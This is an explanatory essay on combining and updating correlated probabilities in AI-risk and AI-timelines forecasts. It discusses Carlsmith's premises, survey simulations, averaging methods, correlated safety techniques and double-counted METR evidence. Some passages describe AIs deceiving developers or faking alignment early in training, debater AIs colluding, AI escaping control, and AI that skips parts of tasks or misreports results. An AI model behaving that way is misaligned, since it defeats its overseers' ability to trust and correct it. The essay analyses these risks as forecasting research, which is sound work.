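The objection that some steps are optional is partly right. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Lifland thought the risk from AI by any route was about 35–40%, compared with 30% for the six premises. According to the 2023 LessWrong post, few catastrophes are likely to skip a premise, with the exception that humans might lose control to a large network of AIs even if each AI in it was aligned, so the third premise might not be needed.

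Critics have also misread the premises. One described the second premise as giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI that acts on its own goals, then accepted a correction. The premise is that there will be strong incentives to build AI with all the abilities listed in the first premise. Someone could give it less than 100% because AI without one of those abilities might be more useful. Another participant in that discussion said a takeover could easily happen without such incentives, in which case the premise would not be a necessary step.

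Lifland's more general complaint was that the premises encourage readers to think about whether some particular system will disempower humanity. Safety requires reaching a state in which no developer deploys such a system, and this may be very hard when there are many developers. For that reason, he thought some of the premises might deserve very high probabilities, which people avoid giving because they seem overconfident. He suggested thinking like a player of strategy board games, who asks which positions would make a good result likely and how to reach them.

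Carlsmith replied that asking about the chance of a nearly ideal future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people misuse AI that works as intended. He agreed that his report could have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which nobody deploys a disempowering system.

### Disagreement between reviewers

The 2023 LessWrong post looked for evidence of missing links by correlating the probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave to each pair of his six premises. A positive correlation means that reviewers who gave a high figure for one premise also tended to give a high figure for the other. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If the correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only about 0.4% of the time.

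The author then told readers to give this almost no weight. The 15 correlations are not independent, because they come from the same few reviewers and the same six premises. The author had also left out one reviewer and filled in some of another's figures, and wondered whether the calculation would have appeared in the post if it had given the opposite result.

Even a much larger sample would, like Field's survey, show only a pattern across people, not a link between events. Suppose one reviewer gives every premise 0.9, assuming the earlier ones are true, and another gives every premise 0.1 on the same assumption. Across the two reviewers, the answers to any two premises are perfectly correlated. Both reviewers have still used the chain rule correctly, and their products, 53% and one in a million, leave nothing out.

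Disagreement between reviewers does link the premises for someone who combines their forecasts, because whether one premise comes true is evidence about which reviewer to believe. A reader who thinks those two reviewers are equally likely to be right gives the first premise a probability of 0.5. If it comes true, the reader should now put 90% on the more worried reviewer. The probability of the second premise then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the premises are strongly linked for this reader.

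The LessWrong post argues that individual forecasters should reason in a similar way. Someone who has lost money betting against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and then Pfizer should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even if they had a separate, careful argument about each company. Likewise, a sceptic who supposes that the first three premises have come true is supposing that people with a different view of AI have been right three times. The sceptic should therefore trust that view more on the fourth, even without understanding why it has been right.

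The post supports this with a theorem about an idealised reasoner. If a simple procedure keeps producing statements, the reasoner's probability for the next one, given that all the earlier ones are true, approaches 1 as the number of statements grows. But the theorem only describes the long run, so it doesn't determine how much anyone should change their mind after three premises.

The post also names general beliefs that could influence more than one premise. Someone who expects sudden changes in many areas of life may think that alignment will be hard and that an AI could take over quickly. Someone impressed by the power of incentives may expect companies to build such AI and to deploy it carelessly. These beliefs work like K in the invented example, and a forecaster who noticed one could estimate the premises' probabilities with and without it.

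### Simulating the uncertainty

A person who isn't sure what probability to give each step can try many values and see what overall probabilities they produce. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, entered in a 2022 competition on AI risk, did this with a version of Carlsmith's premises. Its author, a health economist, surveyed 42 readers of that forum, LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, of whom 14 considered themselves at least marginal experts. For each step, a program picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the answers to get a risk of catastrophe and repeated the process 5,000 times.

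About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The essay's headline risk figure was 1.6%. A simpler calculation from the same survey, without the random draws, had given 18.7%.

The essay explains that the figures are low because one very low draw is enough to make the whole risk small, however high the others are. If four steps each get 60% and a fifth gets 10%, the product is 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise it.

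But the program drew each step separately, so a single run could combine one person's view of alignment with another person's view of whether humans could contain a dangerous AI. This assumes that learning which respondent is right about one step tells us nothing about who is right on the next. The author acknowledged that the method easily fails when the steps are linked. For example, if the first very advanced AI is a detailed simulation of a human brain, that could change both when it arrives and how hard it is to align.

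An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are six steps, and the probability of each is either 0.1 or 0.9, both equally likely. One program draws the six values independently. Another draws one value and uses it for all six steps, as if one of two opposed camps were right about everything.

| | Six independent draws | One draw for all six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of the products | 1.6% | 27% |
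| Geometric mean of the products | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Share of runs with a risk below 3% | 89% | 50% |

The ordinary average is 17 times as high when the values move together. With independent draws, nearly every run includes at least one 0.1, which ruins the product. With a single draw, half of the runs have none, and their product is 53%. (The 1.6% in this table matches the essay's headline figure only by coincidence.)

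The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so for 0.1 and 0.9 it is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3. For six steps it is 0.3 to the sixth power, whether or not the values move together. The version in the third row converts each risk to odds by dividing it by one minus itself, takes the geometric mean of those odds, and converts the result back to a probability, which links between the values change only slightly.

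### Which average to use

The essay's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 runs was 9.6%.

The ordinary average of the probabilities is the right one for deciding how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a person thinks the risk is equally likely to be 90% or one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then half of 90% plus half of almost nothing, or about 45%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.3%, and anyone who sold bets that pay out in a catastrophe at that price would expect to lose heavily.

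One reader illustrated this objection with coins. A fair coin decides whether you toss a second coin that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time. The second toss has a 50% chance of heads. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is about 10% for heads and also about 10% for tails. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives the correct 50%, but only because 99% and 1% are equally far from 50%.

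The essay's method comes from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations. The average number of civilisations is misleading there, because people want to know the chance that there are no others. If a coin toss had decided whether the universe would contain ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, yet there would be a 50% chance of finding nobody. With AI, the quantity being averaged is already a probability, so averaging it gives the overall probability that people want to know.

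The geometric mean of odds is better suited to merging several people's forecasts of the same event. Another reader cited two large tests in which it did better than the ordinary average and the median, but the same source recommended the ordinary average for models that make incompatible assumptions. That use could fit the essay, since its numbers came from a survey. But the essay also treats each run as a world we might live in, and concludes that we are more likely than not to live in a low-risk one. If the runs are possible worlds, each should be weighted by its probability, as the ordinary average does.

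The author defended the geometric mean as a weak preference and thought the spread of results mattered more than any single figure. The spread is informative because low-risk worlds can be the most common kind even when the overall risk is high. But independent draws distort the spread too, as the last row of the table above shows.

The choice of average also affects the essay's check on correlation. A reader suggested multiplying each respondent's own answers together and comparing the results with those of the simulation. The author did so:

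| | Answers drawn separately for each step | Each respondent's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

From these figures, the author thought that correlation might be lowering the result by about 50%, which seemed tolerable for estimates this uncertain. But links between answers barely affect a geometric mean, so the change from 1.6% to 2.3% is a poor measure of their effect. The ordinary average rises from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the 18.7% that the author set out to correct. Mixing the answers cut the estimated risk by a little under half, and using the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average cut it by a further factor of six. Some respondents skipped questions, so the two columns don't use exactly the same data.

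In other checks, the author found more positive correlations between respondents' answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment step. Merging some steps made very low risks less common but hardly changed the geometric mean of the odds. That mean would have stayed low even if the links were strong, for the reason already given.

A simulation can include links by drawing a whole respondent at a time, as in the right-hand column. It can also draw a common cause first and then each step given that cause, or impose a chosen correlation on its inputs, as the AI Futures Model does. Partial links give answers in between. In the six-step case, a program that used one draw for all the steps in half its runs and separate draws in the other half would average 14%.

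Whether to keep each respondent's answers together depends on why the answers are correlated. Mixing answers across respondents destroys real information if the correlation comes from people understanding how the steps are connected, but it removes an error if a general mood makes some people gloomy about every step. Another reader of the essay made much the same point. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and no average can correct for its sample of volunteers from three websites where many people already worry about AI.

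### When one event is enough

Some people instead list many routes to catastrophe and point out that only one has to happen. The probability that at least one happens is 1 minus the probability that none does, and this calculation depends just as much on how the routes are linked.

If ten routes each have a probability of 10%, adding them gives 100%, but adding is correct only if no two can happen together. If they are independent, the probability of at least one is 65%. If they all happen together or not at all, it is 10%. A person who ignores a positive link between the routes will therefore overestimate the danger, whereas ignoring such a link made Silver's method underestimate Trump's chances.

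The temptations are also reversed, because someone who wants a high answer can list more routes. People are reluctant to give any route a probability near zero, which makes each one look more likely than it is. These arguments are harder to check than multiple-stage arguments because people seldom calculate the combined probability. Instead, they say there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to imagine a high probability.

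Lifland's point about the number of developers has this form. Suppose twenty developers each have a 5% chance of deploying an AI that escapes control. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one developer does this is 64%. If they all use the same training method, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the chance stays at 5%.

The LessWrong dialogue about the 24 parts applies the same test to a pessimistic argument. One character says that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that nobody could solve so many problems at the first attempt. The other replies that the same argument could have been made against AI that makes pictures, since it had to learn what hands and birds look like and which colours go together. Those problems were linked, and the same kind of training solved them all. A reader objected that developers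 of image generators could fail and try again, because a bad picture harms nobody. That objection holds even if the problems are linked, but the links still make success at the first attempt more likely than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests.

Another commenter thought a developer's record should affect the estimate. A team that has repeatedly noticed problems only after they occurred is less likely to prevent the next one, and there is more reason to hope a team will prevent a serious problem if it has prevented every minor one so far.

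Links have the opposite effect on safeguards, where safety requires only that at least one works. In engineering, "defence in depth" means using several protections so that one can fail without causing a disaster. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques for making AI safe, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

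A modest shared weakness is enough to bring back most of the danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AIs learn to deceive their developers early in training, in which case each technique fails 90% of the time. If each technique otherwise fails about 6% of the time, its overall chance of failing is still 10%.

| Safeguards | Probability that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Ten independent techniques | 0.00000001% |
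| Ten techniques that share the weakness | 1.7% |
| Eleven techniques that share the weakness | 1.6% |
| Ten that share it, and one unrelated technique that fails 20% of the time | 0.35% |
| Ten techniques that always fail together | 10% |

The unrelated technique is only half as reliable as the others, but adding it helps far more than adding an eleventh of the same kind. Dung and Mai likewise think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances to one that fails less often.

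They then compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train AI. They teach a model from people's ratings, from another AI's ratings, or from the answers of a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
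- AIs start pretending to be aligned early in training;
- training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Two other techniques have less in common. In debate, AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. An AI that had learned early to deceive could defeat representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Representation engineering, unlike debate, doesn't depend on the debaters refusing to collude. In the comparison, only the last condition on the list threatens both techniques. But Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration of debate training in a highly capable general system, and it isn't known whether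 the two techniques work together.

The paper describes its analysis as exploratory, and parts of it are inconsistent. Its table lists one technique, in which a person divides a hard task among several AIs, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The table also contains no probabilities. Two techniques can share a weakness and still rarely fail together, if the condition that exposes it is rare or defeats each of them only some of the time. Calculating the chance that every technique fails would still require estimates of how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under it.

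## Revising the whole set when evidence arrives

News about AI usually concerns one question at a time. For example, forecasters might shorten their timelines after a new model completes longer coding tasks than they expected. Beliefs linked to timelines may have to change too, but how much depends on what the news is evidence for.

To revise a linked set of beliefs, a forecaster identifies the belief that the evidence bears on directly, changes it, and then follows the links to update the others. Computer scientists call this last step belief propagation. Choosing where to start is often harder than calculating the updates, because the same event can be evidence for different things depending on what caused it.

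### Three ways to shorten timelines by the same amount

The invented example forms a small Bayesian network, with arrows from K, the simple recipe, to short timelines (S), hard alignment (H) and a weak policy response (W). We can add a second cause of short timelines, F, which means that AI companies receive a large amount of extra funding. F has a probability of one in three whether or not K is true. Its only arrow points to S, so the probability of S now depends on both K and F.

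| | Extra funding | No extra funding |
|---|---|---|
| K is true | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| K is false | 0.5 | 0.05 |

When we average these figures over the chance of funding, S still has a probability of 0.8 if K is true and 0.2 if K is false. The rest of the example doesn't change.

Suppose the companies announce that they have the extra money. P(S) then rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. But the announcement is not evidence about the recipe, so K, H and W all stay at 0.5.

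The evidence might instead bear on S, as when a forecaster with a good record predicts that AI will arrive within five years. We assume that the prediction depends only on whether AI will arrive by then. Short timelines are evidence for the recipe, so P(K) rises to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. P(H) then rises to 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 ≈ 0.57.

Finally, researchers might publish experiments showing that one simple method keeps improving as they give it more computing power. If the results raise P(K) to 0.83, P(S) and P(H) both become 0.7.

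| What the evidence bears on | K | S | H | S, H and W together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Extra funding | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| S itself | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| K | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Someone who hears that a colleague's probability of short timelines has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore needs to know why before they can tell how far to move their other beliefs. Some reasons could even lower P(H), such as evidence that the current approach to AI, which Forethought thinks may be unusually safe, will lead to advanced AI soon.

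### Jeffrey conditioning

If a forecaster becomes certain of S, the new probability of H is just P(H|S), or 0.68. But most evidence leaves some doubt. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now known as Jeffrey conditioning:

new P(H) = P(H|S) × new P(S) + P(H|not S) × new P(not S)

With a new P(S) of 0.7, this gives 0.68 × 0.7 + 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.57, the same as the third row of the table.

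The rule works only if the evidence leaves P(H|S) and P(H|not S) unchanged, which it does if it affects H only through S. The other two kinds of evidence change both probabilities. Once the companies have extra money, an early arrival is weaker evidence for the recipe, so P(H|S) falls from 0.68 to 0.59. P(H|not S) also falls slightly, to 0.30. The experiments on K raise P(H|S) to 0.77 and P(H|not S) to 0.53, since the recipe now probably exists even if AI arrives late. Applying the rule to S in all three cases gives P(H) = 0.57 each time, which is too high after the funding news and too low after the experiments.

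The forecaster can fix this by applying the rule to the belief that the evidence directly affects. The experiments change the probability of K but not how likely H is if K is true or if K is false, so using K in place of S in the formula gives the correct 0.70.

Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, did something very similar. The project's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He then reweighted all the simulations to match his new probabilities and looked at when they produced "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

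If we simplify Halstead's dates to three periods, simulations in which the Automated Coder arrives before 2030 get about 0.86 times their original weight, those between 2030 and 2035 keep the same weight, and those after 2035 get about twice as much. The reweighting doesn't change the length of takeoff in each simulation. This is reasonable if his doubts apply only to the date of the Automated Coder. But one of his concerns was that alignment problems could hold back coding automation, and the same problems might also slow the stages after it. In that case, the reweighted simulations would underestimate the length of takeoff. Halstead adjusted the takeoff lengths separately, partly to allow for unknown bottlenecks.

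### When two causes share an effect

Evidence can also create links between beliefs that were independent. Suppose fast progress requires either more computing power or new ideas, and either one is enough. Each has a probability of 0.5, independently of the other. There are four equally likely cases: both, computing power alone, ideas alone, and neither.

Fast progress rules out "neither". More computing power is present in two of the three remaining cases, so its probability rises to 0.67, as does that of new ideas. If researchers then find that there were no new ideas, the probability of more computing power rises to 1. If they confirm that there were new ideas, two cases are left, and it falls back to 0.5. Statisticians call this drop "explaining away", because confirming one cause removes the need for the other.

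Here the two causes are independent until someone observes their shared effect. This is the reverse of Reichenbach's example, in which the actors' illnesses were linked until the manager learned about the food.

Explaining away can change beliefs that seem unrelated to the new evidence. In the network above, suppose AI has arrived within the five years, so P(K) is 0.8 and P(H) is 0.68. If we then learn that the companies had the extra funding all along, P(K) falls to 0.64 and P(H) to 0.59. The funding offers another explanation for the early arrival, so K becomes less likely, and hard alignment becomes less likely with it.

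Kokotajlo faced a similar problem in December 2025. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, often 50%. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Time horizons had been growing faster since 2024. One explanation was that the trend was superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If so, AI might soon be able to handle tasks of any length.

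In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo leaned towards a different explanation. In 2024, companies began greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Other benchmarks had sped up too, although there was no theoretical reason to expect them to be superexponential. Companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning at that pace once it used most of their training computing power, so he expected progress to slow towards its long-run average. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised measurements, also predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

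Reinforcement learning made the superexponential explanation less necessary but didn't disprove it, since both explanations could be true. Kokotajlo still called it plausible, though not likely. By April 2026 new models had continued the fast trend, which was some evidence that the slowdown would come later than he had expected, if at all.

### Counting evidence once

Suppose two reports support a claim, and each is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, one report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the reports are independent, the two raise them to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 75%.

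A reader may not know whether the second report is a copy of the first. Suppose each report, if written independently, would favour the claim with probability 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false, and there is a 50% chance that the second was copied. Once the first report favours the claim, the second is only 1.4 times as likely to favour it if the claim is true as if it is false. Two favourable reports would then raise the probability of the claim from 50% to about 81%.

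Double counting evidence for one belief also distorts the beliefs linked to it. If two reports claim S and one repeats the other, P(H) should rise to 0.59, but a forecaster who treats the reports as independent will raise it to 0.64.

A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice even when there is only one report. After the experiments on K raise P(S) to 0.7, the forecaster might treat the shorter timelines as a new reason to believe in K. Doing this once would raise P(K) from 0.83 to 0.89 with no new information.

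In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He also expected faster AI progress in 2026, because he thought AI had become more useful to AI researchers. But he warned in a footnote, "We shouldn't double count this", because his timelines already assumed that progress speeds up as full automation gets closer.

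### How many measurements lie behind "four months"?

In 2026 several organisations gave figures suggesting that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. In the April revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of 4 months and Lifland 4.5, down from 5.5. Both based their estimates on METR's results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cited 4.2 months for software tasks, but Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes that figure to METR too.

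Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites outside evidence that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling "roughly every four months", compared with every seven months previously. Seven months was METR's old estimate, so this is very probably METR's data again.

These statements therefore amount to roughly one measurement. A reader who treated three of them as separate reports, each with the 3-to-1 strength used above, would move from even odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%, when the evidence justifies 75%.

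Measurements in cybersecurity are more independent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute, using its own tasks, estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the research firm Lyptus, which used METR's method but worked with ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

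| Figure | Doubling time | Underlying measurements |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months | METR's coding tasks |
| Software figure cited by AISI | 4.2 months | METR's coding tasks |
| Anthropic | About 4 months | Very probably METR's coding tasks |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | AISI's cyber tasks |
| Lyptus | 5.7 months | Cyber tasks, using METR's method |

The cyber studies are good evidence that progress sped up, since an error in METR's coding tasks wouldn't affect them. They are weaker evidence for a doubling time of exactly four months, because they found longer doubling times and measured a different skill. They also tested some of the same models as METR, so if a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning made those models improve quickly, it could have shortened the doubling time in all the studies.

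Other sources that seem separate also overlap. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a timelines model by one of its researchers as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so the two models share assumptions as well as data. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, draws on METR's task set, which had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The essay also mentions an AI that wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form a machine can run. Greenblatt's revision cites a compiler written by Claude, probably the same one.

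### Do three methods give three answers?

By August the AI Futures Project had two more ways to forecast the Automated Coder. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently", and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

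In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubles programmers' speed today, an uplift of 2, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. It is now 1 and has to reach 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028.

In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After correcting for an unusually strong model, the forecasters got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months instead, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the doubling time was longer than 3.5 months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same calculation gives late 2027.

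The three methods use different data, so their agreement is some evidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and all three use the same model of how computing power and automation affect research. According to a footnote, the forecasters may have been biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his.

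Kokotajlo also compared events with the scenario *AI 2027* and estimated that the world was moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. This check isn't fully independent either, because the measures of pace include the project's own estimates of how much AI speeds up research. He set his forecast one month earlier than the model's and made it slightly more confident. A small adjustment is appropriate when the evidence overlaps this much.

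### What moved the AI Futures forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates for the Automated Coder forward by about a year and a half in April, partly because METR had added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones, and the new version showed a faster trend. The forecasters also re-examined older results. Both the new test and the second look gave better readings of progress that had already happened, so these should replace the old readings rather than count as additional evidence.

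The new evidence included recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, that had kept up the fast trend. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. The forecasters also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who still expected AI research to be automated soon, though those researchers may have been reacting to the same models.

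In December, Kokotajlo had written down what would change his timelines. They would shorten if time horizons kept growing or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen if revenue only doubled or grew less than that. His April revision broadly followed that list. When he was asked in the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* what might move the forecasts next, he said clear evidence that METR's trend was superexponential would make them much shorter.

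New data can make a forecaster less certain. The AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of data should reduce its uncertainty on average. But if the data made timelines look longer, its uncertainty could increase, because the possible dates would be spread over more years.

### Whether the takeoff forecasts moved too

Kokotajlo's argument about training requirements is a reason to expect takeoff forecasts to change along with timelines. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that if companies fully automated coding within a year, it would be a sign that requirements for the later stages are low too.

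In April, Kokotajlo adjusted some of his inputs, which made takeoff slightly faster. The medians for TED-AI and the Automated Coder both moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gaps between the medians hardly changed.

The gap between a forecaster's median dates for two milestones can be longer than their median estimate of how long takeoff between them will last. Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. The time until the Automated Coder and the time from there to TED-AI each have a small chance of being very long, so the median of the total is longer than the sum of the two medians. Greenblatt's median dates for his own milestones are about 3.5 years apart, and his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years.

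It isn't clear that the takeoff forecast should have become much faster in April. Lifland's argument applies if the new evidence showed that every stage of AI development was easier than expected. But Kokotajlo's lower requirement for the Automated Coder might mean only that AI will reach that milestone at a lower level of ability and have further to go afterwards.

Greenblatt's evidence is ambiguous in the same way. He found that AI did extremely well on large software tasks whose results are easy to check, because it could write tests and keep correcting its work until it passed them. But he thought AI's judgement was still quite poor in many areas and was improving much more slowly. Good performance on easily checked tasks is strong evidence for early coding automation, but weaker evidence for rapid progress on research that needs good judgement. Greenblatt thinks short timelines are correlated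 with fast takeoff, and would expect TED-AI to follow sooner if AI took over most of the work of AI research by mid-2028.

In August the forecasters changed their takeoff estimates again, but mostly because of information about takeoff itself. They had previously ignored the time companies need to train a model before they can use improved methods, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Early results from a forthcoming study of research taste suggested a faster takeoff, and Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste. Kokotajlo didn't change his estimate because it was already higher.

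Halstead also applied the same results to timelines. He reasoned that if AI is closer to human-level research taste than he had thought, it is probably closer to human-level coding too. Lifland described the same link in the opposite direction.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel from April and May 2026. Only one question had an earlier published answer to compare with, and despite the paper's title, it was about AI's importance rather than its timing. Panelists forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

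Over nine months, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their forecast little, but about 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expected it by 2050. The institute gave no earlier answer to the same question, so these results don't show how much the panel's timelines moved.

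Two other answers are hard to reconcile. When the survey began, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a little over one doubling in about eight months. But the median expert didn't expect 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more until 2030, which implies that a similar proportional increase, from 3.4 to 8 hours, would take at least three years. The superforecasters' date for those tasks was 2028.

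The median answers to the two questions can come from different people, and some panelists may have expected a sharp slowdown. Or they may have used recent data for the near-term question without carrying it over to the later one. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This gave anyone who had already answered both questions a reason to reconsider both answers.

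### What happened to the forecasts of risk and policy

None of these revisions came with a new estimate of alignment difficulty or of the risk of catastrophe. The institute asked experts whether AI's overall effect on the United States would be good or bad over the next 20 years, and 57.5% expected it to be positive. The institute published no earlier figure for comparison. A higher score for AI's importance doesn't show whether experts became more or less optimistic, since a catastrophe and a great success would both count as important.

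The forecasters may have revised their views of risk without publishing them. A reader who adopts their shorter timelines still has to decide which other beliefs to change, depending on why the timelines shortened. Better measurements of past progress are closest to evidence about S, and would raise P(H) modestly in the invented example. Evidence that AI needs less training than expected is closer to evidence about K, and would raise P(H) more. If progress came mainly from companies spending more, P(H) might not change.

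Halstead's concern about alignment adds a link that the invented example lacks, which is that hard alignment could delay the Automated Coder. A company won't replace its programmers with AI that ignores instructions or misreports its results, however capable it is. Greenblatt found that failures of this kind, such as skipping parts of a task, seriously slowed his attempts to automate safety research. On this view, evidence that AI misbehaves is a reason to expect both harder alignment and longer timelines.

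The policy response is missing for a different reason. Until August, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its published materials implied they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they didn't. The project then decided to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible. Greenblatt said his own forecasts mostly left out aggressive attempts to slow AI, and that this might be a mistake.

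News about a law or treaty should therefore not change the project's dates, except through what it reveals about the technology. But it should change the forecast of anyone who wants to know when AI will actually arrive. Suppose the chance of an Automated Coder by a certain date is 50% with no slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date. If the slowdown is equally likely whether or not the AI would otherwise arrive in time, the overall chance is 35%. The chance is lower if governments are more likely to act when AI is advancing quickly, and higher if rapid progress leaves them too little time to act. One reader of the August update wanted another group to publish regular updates on governance, so that people could read the two together.

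## Why people leave linked beliefs unrevised

When forecasters change their timelines but leave their other forecasts alone, outsiders usually can't tell whether they made a mistake, because nobody knows how strong the links are. Economists have avoided this problem by running experiments in which they create the links themselves, so each question has a correct answer. In these experiments, people react too strongly to evidence they receive more than once, and too weakly when one event should change the probability of another.

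### Estimating a number from overlapping reports

In the experiment by Enke and Zimmermann, participants estimated a hidden number from four computers' signals. The correct method gives each signal a quarter of the weight. Averaging the reports, which overlap because they share one signal, gives that signal 62.5% of the weight and each of the other three 12.5%.

Participants did ten rounds and earned more for accurate estimates. Before starting, they had to answer questions about how the computers produced the reports, and some of these questions required them to calculate overlapping reports themselves.

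In the round where the correct estimate was 7.75 and double counting would have given 9.88, the median estimate was 8 among participants who saw the separate signals and 9.1 among those who saw the overlapping reports. In the round with the largest numbers, the correct estimate was about 38,900, but the median among those who saw overlapping reports was about 30,300, or 22% too low. The two groups' estimates differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds. Double counting cost participants about €2.70 each, nearly half their average earnings for accuracy.

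Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's neglect from 0 (fully corrects for the overlap) to 1 (ignores it). They then varied the task to find out what caused the neglect.

| What participants saw | Median neglect |
|---|---|
| Four separate signals | 0.05 |
| Four overlapping reports | 0.68 |
| Four overlapping reports, with triple the pay for accuracy | 0.65 |
| Four overlapping reports, while trading in a market with feedback after each round | 0.69 |
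| Two overlapping reports of two signals | 0.00 |
| Four overlapping reports of two signals | 0.25 |
| Four overlapping reports, with a hint to think about how the computers produced them | 0.09 |
| Four overlapping reports in some rounds and separate signals in others | 0.02 |

Higher pay made participants spend longer on each round but didn't improve their estimates. Traders saw the true number after every round and could see everyone else's bids, yet they learned little. One reason may be that double counting sometimes gives the closer answer by luck, which makes it hard to learn from only a few rounds of feedback.

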